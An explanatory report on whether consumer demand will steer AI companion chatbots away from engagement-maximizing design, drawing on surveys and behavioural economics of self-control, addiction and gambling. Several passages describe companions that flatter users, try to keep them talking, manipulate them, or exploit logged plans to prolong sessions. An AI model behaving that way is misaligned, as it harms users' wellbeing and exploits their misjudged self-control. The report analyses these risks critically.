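# Will consumer demand steer AI companions away from engagement-maximizing superstimuli?

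## What would it mean for demand to steer AI companions?

An AI companion is a chatbot that companies sell, or people use, mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The two categories overlap because some people also use assistants for company. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report on a Stanford workshop of researchers and companies, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". A person who confides in ChatGPT every night is using it as a companion, even if it is sold as an assistant.

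Companies adjust AI companions in response to what customers do. They see what people pay for, how long they stay and when they cancel. They can run A/B tests, giving two versions of a product to random groups of users and comparing a measure such as the share who return. They can also make users' behaviour part of the reward signal, the score a model is trained to increase. Demand can steer companions through any of these channels. The dispute is over whether it leads to products that people would approve of on reflection or products that keep them using the app longer than they would have liked.

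### How many people use them

User counts for the dedicated apps are large and hard to compare. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists over 660 million users for the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. Some of these figures apparently count everyone who ever signed up, and others only active users. *Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023), an essay for the Danish newspaper Politiken, puts Replika at more than ten million users by 2021.

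Surveys give a better idea of how common the behaviour is, though the results depend heavily on the wording. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as companion users, based on a YouGov online survey of 4,268 American adults in May 2026. It defined companion users broadly, as anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which 66% of the group ticked. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of adult internet users.

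The shares are higher among young people. In 2025, the American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily, according to De Freitas. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that a third of the more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in Gallup's 2026 survey of 16 countries had used AI as a companion. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that nearly half of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

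Most companionship use seems to happen on general-purpose assistants, at least in the United States. In the tables for *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), 54% of companion users said they used ChatGPT most, 27% said Gemini and 1% said Character.AI. The question covered every kind of use, so it may understate companion apps' share of companionship use, but only 8% of these users had used Character.AI at all in the previous six months.

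Companionship is a small part of how people use assistants like ChatGPT. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The report's other figures imply about 700 million weekly users, so 0.15% is still about a million people.

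### The superstimulus

The main worry about AI companions draws on the idea of a superstimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers a natural response more strongly than the thing the response evolved for. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen introduced the idea in the 1950s, after finding that birds would leave their own eggs to sit on larger and more colourful fakes. Mishra's *Irresistible by Design* describes an oystercatcher that ignored its small speckled eggs in favour of a plaster one as big as the bird.

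Deirdre Barrett extended the idea to people in a 2010 book, using examples such as processed food, pornography and television. Søgaard and colleagues applied it to Replika in 2023, arguing that human brains evolved to detect other people and so readily find a person where there is only text. In 2025, Mishra listed what a chatbot exaggerates: endless patience, perfect attentiveness, and approval with none of the friction of a real relationship. De Freitas makes a similar argument from attachment theory, the psychology of whom people turn to for safety and comfort. He calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they reply, seem to empathize, validate, withhold judgment and are always available, a combination that no friend, pet or celebrity offers. In one study he reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users in a similar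 study ranked the assistant below every human relationship.

The analogy is loose in several ways. A superstimulus is defined by the strength of the response it provokes, so it need not be harmful. The oystercatcher loses out because a plaster egg never hatches, but a companion may provide some of the benefits of human company. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger, and he holds that attachment to one "can be beneficial". It is also unclear whether most people respond more strongly to companions than to other people. Among the companion users in the American survey, 59% would rather talk with friends and family and 11% with AI. Unlike oystercatchers, people can also cancel a subscription or warn others, so their buying decisions might correct for mistaken instincts.

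### A planned half hour

Take a user who plans half an hour with a companion each evening and stays for two hours.

Engagement is measured use, counted in minutes, messages or sessions. For this user it is 120 minutes a night. Retention is the share of users who come back, or keep paying, after a given time, and this user comes back every evening. A company can get both numbers from its servers, but it can't see that the user planned to spend half an hour, because that plan exists only in the user's head.

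The planned half hour is a first guess at the user's reflective preference, meaning what a person would choose for themselves in advance, or endorse afterwards, when informed and not tempted. The guess may be wrong, since a user who underrated the conversation might be glad the next morning of all two hours. A harder problem is that preferences change through the relationship itself, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. If a user endorses two hours a night after six months, that may be a considered view or a product of those six months, and the user may be unable to tell which.

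If the user does regret the evening, the most likely explanation is present bias, which means giving the present moment more weight than one would have wanted to beforehand. At dinner the user prefers sleep to a second hour of chat. At ten o'clock, with a warm reply on the screen, the user would rather keep chatting, but by morning they wish they had gone to sleep. Economists use a formal model of this reversal to work out what sellers would offer such a customer.

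The answer depends heavily on whether consumers foresee their own present bias. A naive consumer, who does not, still believes after a month of long evenings that tonight's session will end after half an hour. A sophisticated consumer, who does, may still stay for two hours but may also be willing to pay for a commitment device, which a naive consumer sees no reason to buy. A commitment device is a limit or penalty that people impose on their own later choices, such as a lock that closes the app after thirty minutes and that the user cannot lift until morning.

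Habit formation means that using a companion today raises the desire to use it tomorrow. This differs from a self-control problem, since a person with perfect self-control can knowingly form a habit and be happy with it. But habit can make a self-control problem worse, because each long evening makes the next one harder to cut short. Habit can also separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The user may open the app every night in the third month while enjoying it less than in the first week.

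### Two predictions

Some expect the market to correct itself. In their account, a user gets tired of losing sleep to a companion, cancels, and tells friends why, while reviews warn people who have never tried the product. A rival whose companion winds conversations down after half an hour gains the users who leave, and the first company copies it or shrinks. For this to work, users must notice the problem, blame the product for it, and have an alternative to switch to.

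There is some evidence for each condition. In the American survey, 35% of companion users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much, which is a complaint about sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), and 27% said it sometimes wants to keep them talking. A fifth had asked an AI whether their use was healthy or dependent. Switching also looks easy, since 47% regularly use two or more chatbots. One respondent said they would switch to a better tool "with zero emotional response".

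But that respondent calls AI a tool, and the people who most need to leave may find it hardest. In the same group, 24% would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. They expected to mourn only a pet more.

The rival prediction starts from the claim that sellers earn most from the use that people regret. De Freitas writes that companion apps "typically monetize engagement". If so, the ninety unplanned minutes are worth more to the company than the thirty planned ones. Naive users choose a companion for how the first evenings feel, because they do not expect the later ones to run long. They therefore have no reason to choose a gentler product, which solves a problem they do not believe they have. Søgaard and colleagues expect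 companies that used to compete for attention to compete for intimacy instead, since people act on the advice of those they trust. A team that runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version raises retention will end up encouraging use that people regret, even if nobody at the company intends harm.

Both predictions could hold for different customers. Sophisticated users could buy companions that don't maximize engagement, while naive users fund the rest of the market. The size of each group would then matter more than the argument over which prediction is correct.

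### Why heavy use settles nothing

A user might spend two hours a night with a companion because it is the best part of their day, or because they want to stop and cannot. Research on loneliness shows how similar these two cases can be. In the experiments De Freitas reviews, companions relieved loneliness on each day of a week, but the relief did not build up across sessions. If this pattern continued, a lonely user would have good reason to return every evening but would be no less lonely after a month.

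Comparing heavy users with light ones does not help much in determining whether companions cause harm. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but could not tell whether the loneliness led to the use or resulted from it. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, which would produce the same pattern even if companions did no harm.

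Random assignment gets around this, and the one large experiment of this kind among assistant users is evidence against treating use as a measure of benefit. Zhao and colleagues assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity. The two-week group ended up less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10, p = 0.03), saw more people in person, and was still less lonely two weeks after going back. The effect on loneliness during the break is only just significant. If it is real, AI use was harming these users socially in a way their engagement didn't reflect. Their purchases probably wouldn't reflect it either, because few people would suspect that a productivity tool was making them lonely.

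Users' own reports are also mixed. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 39% of current American chatbot users feel they are growing overly dependent on AI for answers and 22% have felt manipulated, though most also described their experience positively.

### Four tests

Better evidence would connect use to what people planned, paid and later thought.

**Do people pay for limits?** If users expect to spend long evenings with a companion and wish they wouldn't, some should give up money or convenience for a lock that limits their use, and companies should compete to supply one. Low demand for locks would fit the second prediction, but it would fit equally well if hardly anyone regretted their use. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking people beforehand how long they will stay. If people regularly guess thirty minutes, stay for two hours, wish they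 had not, and still decline the lock, they are naive about their own future use.

The second prediction is true only if a large share of revenue comes from people who say they want to use the product less. Evidence that a few heavy users provide most of the revenue wouldn't show this, because those users may be content with their use, like the small number of devoted customers that opera houses depend on. Testing the prediction requires matching each person's payments to whether they want to use the product less, and only the companies hold the payment records.

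**Do restrained products gain share?** If the first prediction is right, they should when price and quality are similar. The dominance of ChatGPT and Gemini over Character.AI is not an example of this, because people mostly choose an assistant for research, work or practical advice rather than for its manner in personal conversation. For the same reason, a company could make its assistant more or less clingy and see little change in sales.

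**Do later ratings match early ones?** Buyers and reviewers mostly judge a companion on early impressions. If those impressions predict how people rate it after a month, their choices are a decent guide to what is good for them. If ratings and use both fall, users are leaving, as the first prediction says. If ratings fall but use does not, users still want the companion after they have stopped liking it, and the seller still makes money from them. Researchers have begun to test this in trials of relationship-seeking AI, models that invite a social bond by claiming feelings or sharing confidences. They have to keep surveying the people who quit, because the ratings of those who remain will look good under either prediction.

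## When do competitive markets sell self-control, and when do they sell temptation?

Someone with present bias might pay in the afternoon for a companion that shuts down at half past ten that night, then pay at half past ten to keep it running. *On the Feasibility of Market Solutions to Self-Control Problems* (Kőszegi, 2005) models which of these two services competing firms would supply, and the model applies to any good that is pleasant now and harmful later. In the model, the outcome depends on whether a tempted customer can buy elsewhere, how freely firms can design their prices, and whether customers foresee their own behaviour.

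### The gap between planned and actual use

The model has three periods. In period 0, a person makes plans and may sign a contract. In period 1, they choose b, the amount of the tempting good, here the hours they spend with a companion over a weekend. The price of an hour is p. The hours bring immediate pleasure u(b), and the pleasure of one more hour, u′(b), shrinks as the hours add up. In period 2, they suffer harm h, such as lost sleep, for each of those hours.

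Two numbers describe how the person weighs the future. The ordinary discount factor δ applies between any period and the next. Present bias is a second factor, β, which is below 1 and further shrinks everything that isn't happening now. In period 0 both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and drops out of the comparison. The planning self, as economists call the person at this stage, wants to stop when the pleasure of another hour just covers its price and its discounted harm:

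u′(b) = p + δh

By period 1 the pleasure is immediate and only the harm is still to come, so β shrinks the harm alone. The tempted self stops at a different point:

u′(b) = p + βδh

The right-hand side is now smaller by (1−β)δh, so the person stays longer than planned. A surcharge of that amount per hour makes them stay only as long as planned, and returning the proceeds as a lump sum leaves them no poorer. For goods with delayed benefits, such as exercise, h is negative, so people do too little and the remedy is a subsidy.

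For example, suppose u(b) = 10b − b², in dollars, so another hour is worth 10 − 2b. Suppose also that extra hours are free (p = 0), as they are under a flat subscription, and that δh = 4 and β = 0.5.

- The planning self solves 10 − 2b = 4 and wants 3 hours.
- The tempted self solves 10 − 2b = 2 and stays for 4.
- The surcharge is (1 − 0.5) × 4 = $2 an hour. The tempted self then solves 10 − 2b = 2 + 2 and leaves after 3.

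After subtracting the harm, the planning self values three hours at $9 and four at $8, so the extra hour leaves this user $1 worse off. The loss can be much larger when the harm is severe. For cigarettes, Kőszegi estimates the surcharge at several dollars a pack.

### An exclusive contract

Kőszegi then asks whether firms would offer the surcharge without a government requiring it. He first assumes that firms compete for customers in period 0 with two-part tariffs (a fixed payment plus a price per hour) and that customers must stay with the firm they choose.

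A sophisticated user in the example wants to pay $2 an hour. If serving them costs nothing, competition forces the firm to give back what it collects, so it pays the user $6 at sign-up. The user stays for three hours, pays $6 in hourly fees, and is a dollar better off than with free access.

A fully naive user sees no need for restraint but ends up with the same contract. At $2 an hour, they expect to stay two hours and keep $2 of the $6 sign-up money, but they stay three hours and hand it all back. The firm sets a high hourly price because it knows the user will stay longer than they expect, and the price limits their use as a side effect. The two types of user face the same price only because of the numbers in this example. In general, the price for naive users may be too high or too low, but Kőszegi finds no systematic shortage of self-control in this market.

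Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier had reached similar results in a 2004 model. They distinguished leisure goods, whose benefits come before their drawbacks, from investment goods, whose drawbacks come first. In their model, firms price leisure goods above cost and investment goods below it. Credit cards fit this pattern, with interest rates well above the cost of lending, and so do gyms that charge a monthly fee and nothing per visit. But Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, point out that firms charging a high price for indulgence could be either selling restraint to sophisticated customers or collecting unexpected charges from naive ones.

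Gym records suggest a good deal of naivety about self-control. *Overestimating Self-Control*, by DellaVigna and Malmendier, tracked 7,978 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a monthly fee of over $70 came 4.8 times a month on average and paid more than $17 per expected visit, although they could have paid $10 a visit. Members who knew their self-control was weak might have accepted the extra expense because a monthly fee makes each visit free. That motive less easily explains why members overestimated their future attendance and put off cancelling when their contracts renewed automatically. DellaVigna and Malmendier name pressure from sales staff and overestimates of future efficiency as the main alternative explanations.

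### A rival next door

In Kőszegi's second market, customers can still sign contracts, but they can buy from any firm in period 1. A rival offers hours at cost, which is zero in the example. The user who took $6 to accept a price of $2 an hour goes to the rival when tempted, chats for four hours and keeps the $6. No firm can afford to offer the $6 contract, so the market provides no restraint.

Gyms can subsidize visits without being undercut, because a member who has already paid for unlimited visits has no reason to buy a day pass from a competitor. But rivals can undercut a firm that adds a surcharge to discourage use, so markets are much better at getting people to do more of something than less of it. A government can impose the surcharge as a tax, which applies to every seller. A monopolist also restrains use to some extent by charging more, and Kőszegi notes that making the market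 for a harmful good more competitive could therefore leave consumers worse off.

Ordinary chatbot conversation looks much like this second market. Many companion users already use two or more chatbots, so if one closes at half past ten, they can switch to another. A companion that holds months of shared history is harder to replace. Kőszegi argues that even small switching costs can make restraint possible again. Naive customers don't look for a cheaper alternative because they underestimate how much they will use it, and sophisticated ones don't want one because they would use more. But attachment to a companion would keep users in a bad contract as well as a good one. Kőszegi also thinks this sort of hold over customers probably weakens a firm's incentive to make its product safer.

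Although an hourly surcharge on companions discourages the user from staying, it also makes every extra hour profitable for the seller, who controls how the companion behaves. A seller who collects $2 an hour has a reason to make the third hour end on a cliffhanger. A tax avoids this problem because the seller doesn't keep the money.

### A limit with an extension button

In the third market, firms can write any contract they like and customers stay with the firm they chose. This market seems ideal for selling self-control, because a firm can offer a plan that cuts the user off after three hours, and a perfectly sophisticated user will buy it.

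Now suppose the user is slightly naive and believes their β is 0.51 when it is 0.50. A competitor offers the same three hours, a gift of 10 cents, and the option of a fourth hour for 98 cents. The user predicts that the fourth hour will feel worth 96 cents, so they expect to decline it and choose this plan for the gift. When the time comes, the hour feels worth a dollar, so they pay for it. The firm makes 88 cents, and the strict plan loses its customers. Other firms can compete by offering a larger gift, but the user still stays for four hours, as they would without a contract.

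Kőszegi's example is a casino that rents cheap hotel rooms to people who expect to gamble very little. The closest equivalent for a companion app would be a time limit with a button that extends it. The company could advertise the limit to people planning their evening, then sell the extension to the same people later that night.

The result is extreme, as Kőszegi says. The seller has to know β almost exactly to set the fee at 98 cents. But the mechanism also works without a fee, whenever a company offers one feature that attracts people who want restraint and another that helps them escape it.

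### Why small mistakes can be expensive

*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) applies the same idea to loans. In the model, borrowers take out a loan and repay it over the next two periods. Sophisticated borrowers get an even repayment schedule that they can't change. Naive borrowers get a contract that is cheap if they repay everything early but carries a large penalty if they put off part of the repayment. They expect to repay early, but they delay and pay the penalty. They also borrow too much because the loan seemed cheap.

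The loss doesn't shrink to zero as the borrower's mistake becomes small, because the contract offers only two very different repayment schedules, and a borrower who is slightly wrong about their own patience can mispredict which one they will choose. In this model, competition changes how much borrowers receive up front but not the repayment options. Banning large penalties for small delays can help, since a borrower who falls slightly behind then pays only a small penalty. American rules on credit cards and mortgages moved toward such a ban in 2008 and 2009.

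How much "slight" naivety matters depends on what "slight" means. If a borrower is 95% sure of their true β and gives a 5% chance to having perfect self-control, lenders can't fool them much. If they are certain of a value that is slightly too high, lenders can fool them completely. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) argue that most realistic beliefs fall between these cases. Someone whose beliefs are spread evenly around the truth still puts 50% probability on having more self-control than they do, and a lender can design the contract around that overestimate. Underestimating their self-control doesn't hurt borrowers in the model, because they turn down any contract that looks bad under their pessimistic beliefs.

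Credit-card profits are at least consistent with this account. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) cite evidence that card companies roughly break even on customers who pay in full every month and earn most of their profits from those who carry a balance.

### Competing for attention

Many online services are free to use and earn money from the time people spend on them. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models a market in which each platform chooses how addictive to be. In the model, making a platform more addictive lowers its total value to users but raises the value of each additional minute once they have joined. Users therefore prefer to join less addictive platforms but spend more time on the more addictive ones.

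One interpretation of this is habit formation. The more a person has used a service, the more they need to use it to feel equally satisfied, so they are worse off and also keener to continue. Another is personalization. People dislike handing over personal data when they sign up, but they find it harder to leave a service that already has it. A companion that remembers everything its user has told it might have both effects.

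Competition can make platforms less addictive or more addictive. A user with several services available can refuse a bad one and still use the others, which limits how addictive each can become. But each platform can also become more addictive to take time away from the others. Which effect is stronger depends on how much attention the user has available. Ichihashi and Kim draw their charts for a user whose benefit from a platform is 1 − e^−(a−d), where a is attention and d is addictiveness, and who loses 0.5 for each unit of attention spent. With only one platform, and no addictiveness, this user would spend 0.69 units of attention on it. Solving the model for one attention limit below 0.69 and one above it gives the following results.

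| Attention available | Platforms | Addictiveness | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (scarce) | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 (scarce) | Two | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 (plentiful) | One | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1.2 (plentiful) | Two | 0.21 | 0.05 |

When attention is scarce, a monopolist already gets all of it and has nothing to gain from making its platform more addictive. Two platforms competing for that fixed total do, and they increase addictiveness at the expense of quality. When attention is plentiful, a monopolist makes its platform more addictive until users are barely willing to join. Competition limits this because users can choose another platform.

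Whether attention is scarce depends more on how people respond to addictive design than on the length of the day. If a more compelling companion gets people to spend more time on chatbots overall, attention is plentiful and competition may help. Competition hurts if the companion only moves them from one app to another. The user in the previous section who planned half an hour and stayed for two looks like a case of plentiful attention, unless the extra ninety minutes came out of another app. Competition is also more harmful when addictive features are expensive to develop. Above a certain cost, competing platforms end up more addictive than they would if they coordinated, however much attention is available. The companies would then make more money under a shared cap on addictiveness.

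The problem arises only when people use several services at once. Ichihashi and Kim show that if users could join only one platform, competing platforms would choose zero addictiveness. Keeping two or three chatbots makes it easier to leave a bad one, but it also gives each company more of the user's time to win from its rivals.

Limits on total use help only partly. A curfew set at the right level stops a monopolist from making its platform addictive at all, but rival platforms still compete for the remaining time. People also wouldn't adopt the curfew individually, because one person's limit doesn't change how a platform treats its millions of users.

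In this model, platforms that charge for access and earn nothing from attention reduce addictiveness to zero, because a less addictive service is better for users and they will pay more to join it. (It is less clear whether chatbot subscriptions work this way, because a company that charges a flat monthly fee still needs people to renew.) Users can still end up worse off than they were with free, addictive services. Suppose a user always spends exactly 0.6 units of attention across two platforms and gives up nothing by doing so. Their gain is about 0.41 when the platforms compete for attention and 0.38 when they compete on price. When platforms compete for attention, an addictive rival is more tempting to switch to, so each platform has to leave the user better off to keep them.

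All of this assumes that users recognize addictive services before joining. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits people who know they are susceptible and stay away for that reason. Naive users would join anyway, which would weaken the main force that makes competition helpful.

### When sellers can tell who is naive

In the models discussed so far, sellers mostly know how naive their customers are on average or by assumption. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) study what happens when sellers can sort customers by naivety and offer each group different terms.

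Their example is a monopoly bank that charges for overdrafts and can identify the customers who overdraw more than others. If these customers overdraw because they value the convenience, the bank lowers their overdraft fee and collects the money through a higher fixed charge, which they willingly pay. If they overdraw by mistake, they won't pay a higher fixed charge for a service they don't expect to use. The bank can profit from them only through the overdraft fee, so it raises that fee.

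Under perfect competition, this sorting can hurt everyone. Suppose half the customers are naive. If banks can't tell the two groups apart, they charge $1 for each dollar overdrawn and use the income to pay people for opening accounts. Sophisticated customers get a benefit worth $5.50 from their account, and naive ones get $3.50. Once banks can tell them apart, sophisticated customers pay no overdraft fee but lose the payment that naive customers' mistakes were funding, so their benefit drops to $5. Naive customers face a fee of $2 per dollar, which stops them from making even useful overdrafts. Their benefit falls to $3, even though they no longer subsidize anyone. Banks make no profit in either case, so they don't gain what the customers lose.

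Sorting customers by naivety doesn't always reduce total welfare. Sometimes the waste comes from sophisticated customers avoiding a charge, as when they skip useful phone calls to stay within their allowance. A firm that recognizes these customers can drop the charge for them so that they make the calls. But in every version of the model, any sorting that helps some people harms others.

Sellers also have more reason to find out which customers are naive than to learn most other things about them. In an ordinary competitive market, people with different tastes sort themselves by picking different products. But naive and sophisticated customers with the same expectations pick the same product, so a firm can't separate them by offering a menu of options and needs other information. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) describe work by Johannes Johnen on a firm that has learned which of its existing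 customers are naive. Suppose half are, and each will pay $10 in charges they don't expect. A rival that can't tell which customers are naive can't afford to offer any of them more than $5 to switch. The informed firm can match that offer for only its naive customers and keep the other $5 from each.

In 2017 the best evidence of such sorting came from lending. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) cite studies in which lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated groups, and credit card companies sent less educated households offers with low introductory rates and high late fees. Heidhues and Kőszegi also suggest that the complexity of the words in someone's emails might indicate naivety.

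A companion's records would reveal far more than that, because people tell companions their plans. A user who writes at nine in the evening that they can only stay ten minutes, and logs off at one in the morning, has given the companion both a forecast and an outcome. A few months of such records would give a good estimate of how much the user misjudges their own self-control. That removes much of the practical objection to Kőszegi's third market, where the seller needed to know β. The companion could also use the records to help the user, for instance by reminding them of their plan at ten past nine. The theory implies that companies have a motive to exploit such records, but it doesn't show that any of them do.

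Asking for consent would probably not solve the problem. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) report from work in progress that naive customers agree too easily because they don't realize the firm will use the information against them.

### Should the planning self win?

If we call four hours too many, we are siding with the planning self. In the example, the tempted self values three hours at $15 and four at $16, so it gains a dollar from the extra hour, while the planning self loses a dollar. We can't tell from these valuations alone which self to believe.

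Kőszegi accepts that the three-period model doesn't settle this, but gives three reasons for siding with the planner. First, people face these choices repeatedly. On every day before a given weekend, the person prefers three hours, and they prefer four only on the weekend itself. Second, in models with many periods, moving consumption towards what earlier selves wanted makes every self better off, because each gains from restraint at all the other times. Third, the momentary desire for more may be a mistake, for instance when a notification sets off a craving.

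The second argument is the strongest because it doesn't require choosing between selves. It applies best to habits that do lasting harm. It is less persuasive for a single evening whose worst result is a tired morning, or for a user who would otherwise have sat alone. The planning self can also lack information, as when someone who has never confided in a companion sets aside only half an hour because they underestimate how much it will help them. And as Kirk and colleagues argued, a long relationship can change what people want, so a user in month six may disagree with the plan they made in month one.

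Surcharges deal with part of this objection. Kőszegi notes that a price per hour remains the best remedy even when people can't predict how much they will enjoy themselves, as long as the harm is known. A user paying $2 an hour can still stay late on a night when they really need to talk, while a hard cutoff would end that conversation.

### Do people learn, and do sellers fear for their reputation?

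Naive users might not stay naive. Someone who stays on longer than they intended every night for a month has plenty of evidence about their self-control. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) mention a model by Nageeb Ali in which overconfident people keep their options open, see themselves give in, and so tend to lose their overconfidence. Given that result, Heidhues and Kőszegi find it puzzling that so many people remain overconfident. Their own model takes beliefs as given, so it can't explain where they come from.

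Partial learning can also make things worse. A borrower who has become more pessimistic about their self-control, but not pessimistic enough, may choose a more expensive loan for discipline and then break the schedule anyway. A companion user might similarly pay extra for a plan with limits and override them every night. People may also notice a problem and not act on it, like the gym members who kept putting off their cancellations.

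Reputation is harder to assess because these models mostly leave it out. In Kőszegi's model, a firm contracts with each customer only once. An AI companion company sells to the same people for years, so fear of cancellations and bad reviews could give it good reason to give up some profitable late-night use.

But the people best able to warn others may have little to complain about. Where naive customers subsidize sophisticated ones, a careful user, such as a cardholder who collects rewards and never pays interest, gets an unusually good deal and may honestly recommend it. Rivals may not want to spread the warning either. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) discuss work by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which firms lose money on customers who have been taught to avoid hidden charges.

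Advisers don't reliably protect consumers from their mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) review evidence that financial advisers tend to encourage investors' mistakes, and that sellers on a price-comparison site responded by advertising low prices and adding high surcharges. They conclude that competition often lowers prices but is unlikely, on average, to fix products designed around customers' mistakes. The evidence comes mainly from finance, where charges are hard to understand but eventually appear on a statement, whereas users of companion apps get no such record of harms like lost sleep.

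### The case for the rational addict

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy took the opposite view in their 1988 paper *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They modelled addiction as habit formation in people who look ahead and have consistent preferences. These people know that the habit will grow and may do lasting damage, and they take this into account when deciding whether to start. In the model, they become addicted only if they judge the whole path to be worth it. An addict may be unhappy but expects to be even unhappier without the habit.

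Becker and Murphy assume that people have no present bias (β = 1 in Kőszegi's terms). The best surcharge is then zero however harmful the product is, unless it also hurts other people, and nobody needs a firm or a government to protect them from themselves. Kőszegi objects that this conclusion holds only if β is exactly 1, since even a small present bias justifies a large surcharge when the harm is great. But one of his results favours Becker and Murphy's side. If people with present bias understand that a product is addictive, the best surcharge is smaller, sometimes much smaller, because fear of getting hooked already makes them cautious.

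We can't tell from usage figures which of the two views is right. The user in the example stays for four hours because β is 0.5 and the harm is $4 an hour. A user with no present bias and a harm of $2 an hour would also stay for four, since 10 − 2b = 2 in both cases. The two users would look identical in a company's server logs, although only the first needs a $2 surcharge.

Regret alone doesn't show that someone has a self-control problem. In 1995, Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos extended the theory of rational addiction to people who don't know in advance how easily they will get hooked. Some of them try the product, turn out to be susceptible and wish they had never started, even though trying it was a reasonable choice given what they knew. But such people would not underestimate their use week after week, or pay for a lock on something they could just stop using.

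## Does gambling earn its money from people who regret it?

Online gambling is a good test of these models because operators record every bet and researchers have standard questionnaires for finding people whose gambling harms them. But few studies combine the two. The rest use either account records, which don't show whether the biggest spenders are harmed, or surveys, which rely on people's memory of what they spent.

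### Heavy spenders and problem gamblers

A small share of customers bets most of the money. Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Differences in online gambling expenditure*, analysed the accounts of 926,086 people who gambled on 15 websites in six countries in October 2025. The top fifth of players bet 95% of the money in the United States, the highest share, and 79% in the Netherlands, the lowest. Canada, Spain, Britain and Germany were in between.

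Players bet much more than they lose, because they bet their winnings again. The average British player bet €2,123 that month and lost €117. Deposits better reflect what people put in, and they are somewhat less concentrated than bets. The top fifth of players made 90% of deposits in the United States and Canada, 79% in Britain and Spain, 73% in Germany and 71% in the Netherlands. Germany and the Netherlands cap monthly deposits, which may explain their lower figures, although the websites weren't a random sample. Auer and Griffiths also cite a study of 140,000 British online gamblers in which a fifth of the players provided 89% of revenue.

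None of these records identifies problem gamblers, meaning people who can't control their gambling or whose gambling damages their finances, health or relationships. Heavy spending isn't a reliable sign of these problems, and someone on a low income can be harmed by losing small sums.

*Is the economic model of gambling dependent on problem gambling?* (Wardle, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses surveys of British people who bet on sports at least monthly. The first survey asked 3,865 people about their spending in the three months before the pandemic, and the second asked 2,980 of them about August to October 2020. Both times, participants completed the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question screen on which a score of 3 or more indicates at least moderate risk. People who scored 3 or more made up 13% of the sample in the first survey and 14% in the second.

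The research firm Gemini Research estimated how much of Connecticut's gambling revenue comes from problem gamblers, who make up 1.8% of adults there. It did the study for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024). The main survey reached 5,239 adults, with a 12% response rate, according to a UMass presentation. The table shows each group's share of reported spending.

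| Type of gambling | Connecticut, 2023: problem gamblers | Britain, before the pandemic: moderate-risk and problem gamblers | Britain, autumn 2020: moderate-risk and problem gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 12.4% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Sports betting (online only for Britain) | 51.0% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Online casinos | 21.4% | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| All gambling | 21.5% | 28.5% | 43.5% |

The studies give similar results for lotteries but for little else. One reason is that the Connecticut column uses a stricter category. Adding the state's "at-risk" gamblers, another 4.9% of adults, would raise the total share from 21.5% to about 71%. The other reason is that a few people can change the result. If the Connecticut sample matched the population, it contained only about 94 problem gamblers, and fewer who bet on sports. In Britain, one person reported spending over £50,000 on online sports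 betting in three months. An answer of that size would be more than a tenth of the total spending that all 2,770 online sports bettors reported for the first period.

Problem gamblers seem to provide far more than their share of the money, but heavy spending is common among other people too. In the British survey, spending was almost as unequal among people who scored zero on the screen as among those at risk, and the zero scorers provided over 40% of the total. The screen measures harm and loss of control, which are only a rough guide to regret.

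Operators could produce better estimates by screening their own customers. Wardle and colleagues note that the British regulator has asked companies what share of their revenue comes from people with gambling problems but treats the answers as commercially confidential.

### What bettors misjudge

*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) combines betting account records with survey answers from the same 444 Americans. The participants, recruited through social media advertisements, bet at least weekly and were asked to link all their main betting accounts to the study. They completed three surveys between April and June 2024. The median participant had been betting $153 a week, and more than a quarter over $1,000. Almost all were men, and 82% had a university degree.

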